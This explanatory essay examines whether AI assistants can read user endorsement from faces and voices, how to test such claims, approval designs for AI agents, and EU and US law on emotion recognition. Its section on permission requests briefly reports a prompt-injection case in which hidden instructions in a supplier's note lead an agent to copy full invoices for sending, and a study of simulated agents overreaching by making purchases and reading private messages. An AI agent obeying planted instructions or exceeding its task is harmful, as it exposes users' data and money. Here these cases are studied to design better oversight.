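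The participants in the taxi study did not know that their facial reactions were being used to teach a system. Users of a commercial product would find out from its settings, the news or their own experience. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to control it. In their example, one person could steer a hospital robot in ways that obstruct other people.

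Some users would start making expressions on purpose. Someone who wants a shorter answer might sigh loudly, as people already do with each other. If the assistant reliably treats the sigh as a request, the sigh becomes a deliberate signal, like a nod in answer to a question. That could be convenient, but it works only if users know which signals count and can produce them, so a man whose face barely moves would need another way to say the same thing.

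Some users would suppress their reactions to protect their privacy or avoid interruptions. In the example of 1,000 actions, the detector's false alarms lead to 190 unnecessary questions. Users would soon discover that saying "fine" brightly makes the questions stop, just as employees at Canon's subsidiary in Beijing had to smile to open the door. Suppose half of the 40 objections that the detector used to catch now sound cheerful. It would then catch only 20 of the 50 objections, and its sensitivity would fall from 80% to 40%.

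If users adopted a cheerful tone to keep the assistant quiet, the developer might not notice. Contented users would brighten their voices too, so the assistant would raise fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct ones. It would ask fewer questions and record more cheerful replies, which would look like growing satisfaction on the company's charts. If the company then trained the next model on those replies, it would reward the model for cheerfulness that users had put on.

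## How should a system that claims to read these signals be tested?

If users have learned to sound cheerful to avoid questions, a developer can't judge an assistant by how cheerful they sound. The developer needs a test that would expose the assistant's mistakes. Much of the procedure below comes from the methods medical researchers use to evaluate new scans and blood tests.

### State the claim and the decision

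To be testable, a claim must specify whose signals the system will use, what it will infer from them and what will happen as a result. "Our assistant understands how users feel" is too vague. A testable claim would be "After describing a planned action, the assistant can detect from an adult user's voice when the user does not endorse it, accurately enough to decide when to ask before acting."

The decision also determines how high the estimated probability should be before the system raises a flag. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use a threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries suggested thresholds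 from 5% to 40%.

Testers should set the threshold before they see any results, based on how much harm false positives and false negatives would each cause. Otherwise they can try many thresholds and report the one that happened to work best.

### Ask the user in private

The best available measure of whether users endorse what an assistant did is the answer they give privately, after seeing what it did and while they can still reverse it without penalty. In a test with emails, researchers could hold each message in a queue, show the user its exact text and recipients, and ask whether it should go out.

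Each condition prevents a particular error. Privacy matters because people find it awkward to refuse, as the experiments with unlocked phones showed. Users need to see the result because otherwise they may be pleased about a booking that does not exist. If an action were hard to reverse, some users would let it stand even if they did not want it. Researchers can also ask users again a few days later whether they still approve.

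Testers have to ask all users, or a random sample of them, whether they objected, including those the system did not flag. Otherwise testers may never find the objections the system missed, just as polygraph studies based on confessions can miss the polygraph's errors. Whoever records the answers should not know what the system predicted.

Even a careful criterion measures endorsement in only one way, and another measure might change the conclusion. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Ryan Sangbaek Kim, Research Communities by Springer Nature, 2026) describes an analysis of 351,734 written accounts of relationships, which tested whether more complex stories were more emotional. The correlation was −0.061 with a measure that let positive and negative sentences cancel out, and 0.186 and 0.220 with two measures that reduced this cancellation. All three correlations are weak and concern only text, but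 the choice of measure changed the direction of the result.

Speech research has a similar problem. On the same Italian recordings, Giordano and colleagues' best model scored 0.825 against the emotion each speaker was told to act, and their best model for listeners' majority votes scored 0.746. A tester of the email assistant could repeat the analysis with a second criterion, such as whether users cancelled the message, and report both results.

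### Record ordinary use

The test should use spontaneous behaviour from people doing their own tasks, and the assistant's unwanted actions should be about as common as in real use. In most of the polygraph studies the National Research Council reviewed, around half of the examinees were guilty. A test in which users object to half of an assistant's actions would be similarly unrealistic. Researchers could plant harmless mistakes to collect more objections, but should report those results separately.

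How people enter a study can also distort its results. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested whether software could detect the infection from recordings of 67,842 people who had taken a laboratory (PCR) test. Their best model scored 0.846 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But many participants had taken the PCR test because they had symptoms, so a model could do well just by detecting a cough. When the researchers compared infected and uninfected people of the same age and gender with the same symptoms, the score fell to 0.619.

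The test should also include unclear cases, because an assistant can't exclude ambiguous users. *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing* (2026) reports that annotators agreed fully on only about 20% of utterances in one dataset, and that models of faces and voices scored higher as researchers removed the utterances annotators disagreed on. If the assistant sometimes returns no result, the tester should report how often this happens and what the assistant would then do.

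### Keep people and places separate

A model trained on recordings of a test speaker may recognise the voice instead of the emotion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained and tested seven speech-emotion models from five published papers, first with the same speakers in the training and test data, then with different speakers in each. Accuracy fell in all 21 comparisons, by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points. One model's accuracy fell from 89% to 30% on a collection with only four speakers.

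Recognising voices may not explain the whole drop on new speakers. In some of the studies, researchers made altered copies of recordings before splitting them into training and test sets, so a test clip could have a near-duplicate in the training data. Holding out speakers also left fewer speakers to train on. But one of Yeh and colleagues' depression models fell from 97.65% to 58.74% on new speakers with the same amount of training data.

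Testers should also hold out whole settings and recording sources, because lie detectors often did little better than chance on unfamiliar collections. They should use the final test data only once, since repeated attempts would let them choose a version that suited the particular people in it. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026), for example, used a separate set of people to choose among versions of a model, then ran each configuration once on the test set.

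If a personal assistant adapts to its user's voice, its developer can justify training it on a user's earlier recordings and testing it on later ones. The developer should report the results for new users separately.

### Compare the system with three simpler ones

The first baseline is a program that always gives the most common answer, such as "go ahead". Published models sometimes fail to beat it. On the sarcastic and ironic clips used by Chen and colleagues, always guessing the most common emotion would have been correct 39% of the time, and none of the five models did better using sound alone. In the data used by Yeh and colleagues, 133 of 189 people were not depressed, so calling everyone "not depressed" would be right 70% of the time. The 58.74% above is unimpressive by comparison, although it counts clips rather than people.

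The second baseline is a system that has only the user's words. *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition* found that words alone can do as well as sound alone or better. *EmoRouter* (2026) describes one model that did better with automatic transcripts, even imperfect ones, than with the sound on all four benchmarks. Jing and Laban recommend using the same model with and without the sound, because switching to a separate text model would mix the effect of the voice with other differences between the models.

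The third baseline uses both the words and the context. For the email assistant, context includes what the user originally asked for, who will receive the message and whether the user has just corrected a similar draft. For example, the user probably doesn't want to send an email addressed to the wrong person, no matter how they sound.

### What does the voice add?

Incremental validity is the gain from adding a new measure to the information a system already has. Suppose an assistant plans 1,000 actions, and users do not want 50 of them. Each detector in the table may flag 100 actions. The assistant asks about the flagged actions and carries out the rest. A false objection is a flag on a wanted action, and leads to one unnecessary question. A false approval is an unwanted action that the detector misses, and in this example does as much harm as 30 questions. The total harm, measured in questions,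 is the number of questions asked plus 30 times the number of false approvals.

| System | Questions | Unwanted actions caught | False approvals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go ahead | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Voice alone | 100 | 20 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Words alone | 100 | 25 | 25 | 850 |
| Words and context | 100 | 34 | 16 | 580 |
| Words, context and voice | 100 | 36 | 14 | 520 |

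A system using voice alone catches 20 unwanted actions, but adding voice to words and context catches only two more, because words and context already reveal most of the same objections. Adding voice reduces the overall burden by the equivalent of 60 questions, or five minutes per 1,000 actions if each question takes five seconds. The developer would have to weigh that saving against analysing everything users say.

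Two extra catches could also be luck. For example, the version with the voice might have caught four objections that the other missed, and missed two that the other caught. Six coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than two-thirds of the time. The tester would need to test many more actions to know whether the voice helped.

Coppock and colleagues' COVID study is a good model for this kind of comparison because the researchers used laboratory tests to establish who was infected and fixed their analysis plan in advance. In a simulated general population, a classifier using reported symptoms and basic facts such as age scored 0.757, one using audio scored 0.733, and one using both scored 0.787. The 0.03 gain from adding audio was statistically clear, but whether it made the test more useful depended on how common the infection was and how harmful errors were.

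Emotion researchers have found similarly modest gains. *When Audio and Video Mislead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on two collections of dialogue, for six comparisons in all. Each model was given the transcript of a line and up to ten earlier lines, and then the sound or the video was added. Adding the sound raised accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 percentage points, and four of those gains were statistically clear. Adding the video raised accuracy in only two.

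Kim and colleagues also replaced the real sound and video with material from an unrelated conversation. For one model, the real material had added about one point of accuracy on clips from the sitcom *Friends*, but the unrelated material changed 19% of its answers. A channel can therefore mislead a model often while helping it very little. (The labels came from observers, so even the gains concern perceived emotion.)

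Testers should report the results for face and voice alone as well as the gain from adding them to the words, because a small gain could mean that the model combined the channels badly rather than that the face or voice lacks information. *Words Speak Louder?* (2026) examines 620 clips whose words point to the wrong answer. Three models were right on 61% to 69% of them from silent video, but on only 13% to 22% when they also had the transcript. Tone may also help where words are a poor guide. In *PAIR* (2026), a conversational agent's estimates of users' arousal from transcripts correlated at only 0.236 with the users' own reports.

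### Look behind the average

A system that outputs probabilities should be well calibrated. If it gives each of 200 actions a 10% chance of being unwanted, about 20 of them should be unwanted. The accuracy index used for the polygraph does not measure calibration, because it depends only on how a system ranks cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all the tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave the index unchanged, although even women at very high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery.

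They recommend reporting the index, a calibration plot, a measure of usefulness that includes the consequences of errors, and a plot of the probabilities the model gave to cases and non-cases. Of the 32 measures they examined, only F1, which is common in emotion research, met neither of their two main criteria. A model with the correct probabilities does not always get the best F1, and F1 does not weigh false positives and false negatives by their actual consequences.

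Testers also need to count errors separately for groups such as people with Parkinson's disease, autistic people and speakers with different accents, which requires deliberately recruiting enough people from each group. If a study includes only ten objections from people with stiff faces and the system catches eight, its true sensitivity for them could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

Next, researchers should test what happens when people hide or feign reactions. They could randomly assign participants to three groups: one behaves naturally, one is told that a cheerful tone stops the questions, and one is paid to conceal objections from the system while still answering truthfully in private. Even without such encouragement, some participants in *PAIR* softened their wording or said outright how strongly they felt, to make up for the agent's misreadings.

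Finally, the tester should repeat the measurements. Running the same recording twice shows whether the software is consistent. Recording the same people again in another week shows whether the result depends on a cold, a new microphone or a bad day. The tester should also test the system again whenever the model, or even the prompt, changes.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose the assistant acts without asking 300 times and the users endorse every action. The true rate of false approvals could still be about 1%. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false approvals in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

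(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

If a system makes no false approvals in a large number of trials, *n*, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of false approvals is about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the tester would need about 3,000 trials without a false approval. An assistant that takes 20 unprompted actions a day and makes a mistake every five days on average has an error rate of 1%, and it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a mistake. With smaller samples, a clean record proves very little. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which concerns a method for evaluating AI systems, reports no false detections in 20 cases and calculates that the true rate could be as high as 13.9%.

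The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred recordings of ten people count as far fewer than 300 independent trials, because someone who hides displeasure in one recording will probably hide it in others.

An assistant may make no false approvals because users rarely object. If they object to only one action in 200, an assistant with no detector has a 22% chance of getting through 300 actions without a false approval. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of objections, the tester needs about 300 actual objections, all of them caught. If users object to 5% of actions, collecting those objections would take about 6,000 actions.

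### Publish the whole result

Medical journals already have a standard, STARD, for reporting studies of how accurate a diagnostic test is. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* has 30 items, including the test's intended use, the reason for choosing the criterion it is compared with, how researchers handled unclear results, and a table comparing the test's results with the criterion. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) adds or modifies 18 items for studies of AI, agreed through a process involving more than 240 people. The additions cover the datasets, how developers evaluated the AI, and bias between groups.

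A checklist makes omissions easier to see but does not prevent them. In one copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, filled in for a study that analysed sound recordings, the spaces for sample size, error and fairness analysis, adverse events and registration are blank.

Emotion and deception researchers now often test systems on speakers who weren't in the training data, and many compare results from audio or video with results from a transcript alone. They less often check results against something other than observers' judgments, use realistic base rates, or include a baseline that combines words with context. They even more rarely check calibration, take repeated measurements, or test people who hide their reactions. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether faces or voices reveal users' private, informed endorsement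 of an assistant's actions, so a developer who claims to detect endorsement would have to run one.

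## What should an assistant do instead, and what does the law allow?

Until a system passes such a test, the obvious way to find out whether users endorse what an assistant does is to ask them. Many AI agents (assistants that carry out multi-step tasks) already do this, and studies from 2026 show how well it works.

### Five ways to get approval

An assistant that has drafted an email could use any of these methods, alone or together.

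| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | "Shall I send it?" | People may say yes out of habit |
| Show a preview | The exact text and recipients | Reading it takes time |
| Get limited permission | "Answer my team's questions about the meeting until Friday" | It may cover a case the user did not foresee |
| Offer undo | A 30-second delay before the email leaves | The user may not notice in time |
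| Review later | A list of everything sent that day | Any harm has already happened |

A "yes" to a specific question normally gives permission for that action. An undo button makes mistakes easier to fix, but leaving it unused doesn't give permission, since the user may not have noticed that the assistant sent an email. A later review by the user comes closest to measuring endorsement, because it allows time to reflect.

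A sensible assistant would decide how much to check with the user based on the possible harm. It could check a calendar without asking, move a message to a folder and offer undo, and show a preview before emailing a client or deleting photographs. Many people who use agents at work make similar distinctions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 98% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 81% were more willing when the access had clear limits. But 69% were less willing to let an agent delete files.

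### How closely do people read the requests?

Only 48% of those practitioners said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, a fifth approved by default, and a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that checking defeats the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

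The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed.

An automatic check can reduce the number of questions an assistant asks, but it cannot replace the user's approval. Anthropic designed its check to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Those criteria don't distinguish between two drafts of an email to a client, since sending either would be equally irreversible, and only the user knows which one should go out.

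People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the gap is a reason to ask about a whole task before asking about each step.

Asking also fails when people turn it off or cannot understand the question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request for approval did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" names a script but does not show what it will do.

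*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. An assistant should therefore be easy to stop while it works.

### What should a request show?

A request can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into "report.csv", which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file's name doesn't show that it contains the full invoices.

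Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
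| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information seems to have helped, but people took about twice as long. The statement of combined effect may not have added to the gain, since the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, and 12 decisions are too few to tire people as a day's work might. Even so, people using the best design approved about one unsafe request in four.

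Standing permissions avoid some of this repetition, but people are reluctant to commit to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated agent for a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action individually. Another first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

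The group with rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules. It blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% in the group that approved each action. Most actions that got through did so because participants approved them when asked. Recruitment for the group with rules continued after recruitment for the other groups had closed, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

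Yan counted an action as going too far if the task did not require it, whether or not the participant wanted it. Someone who bought the lounge pass may have been glad to have it. The group with rules did not clearly act against its earlier preferences more than the other groups did, so the experiment does not show that rules led to more unwanted actions.

### Using hesitation in one direction only

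Facial and vocal signals could still be useful if the assistant treats them only as reasons to ask a question. Apparent distress or hesitation may lead it to pause and ask, but apparent approval never replaces an answer. If a user haltingly says "fine" to a draft email, the assistant might ask, "Do you want to change anything first?" If she smiles at the draft without answering, the assistant doesn't send it.

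The rule limits the damage from a wrong reading. If the assistant detects an objection that isn't there, the user only has to answer an unnecessary question, and if it misses a real one, she is no worse off than if it had no detector. This holds only if the developer ignores how users sound when deciding which actions always require the assistant to ask first. An assistant that asks cheerful users fewer of those questions is treating cheerfulness as approval.

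False alarms are still a problem. Anthropic's testers seem to have become careless after many requests, so the 190 unnecessary questions in the earlier example could make users less careful when they answer the ones that matter.

The assistant also has to analyse everything a user says to find the few hesitant replies, and its microphone may pick up other people in the room. A developer could reduce this intrusion by leaving the feature off until the user turns it on, processing the sound on the user's device, and deleting the scores immediately. It should not use the scores for advertising or training.

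Extra questions prompted by a user's face or voice would burden some people more than others. A man who stutters might have to confirm every email twice, while someone who hides her displeasure would get no extra protection. Constantly doubting a person's "yes" is also disrespectful. The assistant should ask at most one extra question per action and accept the answer, and users should be able to turn off the extra questions while keeping the ordinary ones.

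Analysing a person's words may provide most of the benefit of analysing their face and voice, with fewer drawbacks. "Hang on" and "I suppose so" are good reasons to pause, and the assistant can recognise them from a transcript.

### When a user cannot speak or press a button

Some people cannot speak or use their hands, permanently or temporarily, like a surgeon wearing sterile gloves. An assistant that accepted only spoken or typed answers would exclude them.

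Many of these people can still give a deliberate signal. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor almost completely paralysed by a stroke, dictated a book in the 1990s by blinking one eyelid as someone recited the alphabet. A user could agree with an assistant that looking up means "yes" and closing both eyes means "no", so that the camera detects an answer instead of inferring a feeling. To avoid mistaking an ordinary blink for a reply, the assistant could ask both "Shall I send it?" and "Shall I keep it as a draft?", and act only if the answers are consistent.

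The case for using passive signals is strongest when a person can't give deliberate ones. For example, a feeding robot should withdraw the spoon if the person turns away. Software might also choose music that seems to calm someone, since a wrong guess does little harm. But a relaxed face would not authorise an operation or a bank transfer. Someone with legal authority would have to make those decisions.

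### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Because the definition includes intentions, it would probably cover software that uses a person's voice to judge whether they want an email sent. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* add that companies cannot avoid the rules by calling an emotion an "attitude". The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which the EU's courts can overrule.

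| What the system does | Does the definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Infers anger from the voice alone | Yes |
| Infers unhappiness from a frown | Yes |
| Infers emotion from the way someone types | Yes |
| Infers emotion only from the words of a written text | No |
| Records that someone smiled, without inferring an emotion | No |
| Detects pain or fatigue | No |

An assistant that analysed only a transcript of the user's speech would probably fall outside the definition too, because it would be judging the words rather than the voice.

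Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets "workplace" to include job interviews. A call centre may not monitor its employees' voices for anger, but the ban does not cover monitoring customers' voices. A school may not require students to use a language-learning app that infers their emotions, though a person may use one at home.

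The exceptions are narrow and, according to the European Commission, do not cover software that looks for burnout or depression at work, or general monitoring of stress. Under its guidelines, an employer may use a digital assistant that measures employees' anxiety only where stress would create a specific danger, such as near dangerous machinery. An office assistant that paused whenever an employee's voice sounded distressed would therefore probably be illegal, even if it used the signal only to ask a question.

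Outside workplaces and schools, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but treats it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* reports that draft guidelines class smartwatches that infer feelings from heart rate as high-risk.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban on emotion recognition at work remains in place. The amendments added two practices to the Act's list of prohibitions and removed none, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

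The duty to inform people was not postponed in the same way. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) say it applies from 2 August 2026. An organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell people by the time they are first exposed to it, for instance with a pop-up before a game that records players' faces. The AI Act does not require the notice to explain why the system is in use, although data-protection law may (European Commission, 2026). Giving notice also does not make an otherwise illegal use legal.

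National authorities gained enforcement powers on the same day. But enforcement can begin only where a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

### Biometric privacy in the United States

American biometric-privacy laws mostly concern data that can identify people rather than judgments about their feelings. One of the strictest is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, eye scans, voiceprints and scans of the hand or face. A company must explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a signed release, which can be electronic. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

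Whether the Illinois law covers an emotion detector depends on how the detector works. Software that maps points on a face might create a scan of its geometry. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case against Meta that the law does not cover face data that cannot identify anyone.

Voice-only systems raise the same difficulty. A recording is not necessarily a voiceprint, so software that measures only pitch and pauses may fall outside the Illinois law. In 2022, however, a federal judge in Illinois allowed a customer to proceed with a claim against McDonald's, alleging that its drive-through assistant had extracted voiceprint data, including pitch. Text-only systems carry less legal risk because the Illinois law expressly excludes writing samples.

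Under a separate Illinois law, in force since 2020, employers who use AI to analyse applicants' video interviews must tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and obtain their consent. In the EU, employers may not use AI to infer applicants' emotions from these interviews, even with the applicants' consent.

### What developers forbid

In June 2022, before the AI Act became law, Microsoft announced that it would remove emotion inference from Azure Face, a face-analysis service for other companies. It cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups, and privacy concerns. New customers were barred immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023 to stop using it. Microsoft said it would still use the technology in products for people with disabilities, such as Seeing AI, an app that describes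 the world to blind people.

Removing one service now has less effect, because people can ask a general-purpose model what emotion a face expresses, as researchers did with GPT-5 and Gemini in the tests described earlier. Companies can instead restrict how customers use these models. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons.

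That rule closely resembles the EU's ban and, like the ban, does not cover the home. A consumer assistant that treated a contented voice as permission to send an email would not break it.
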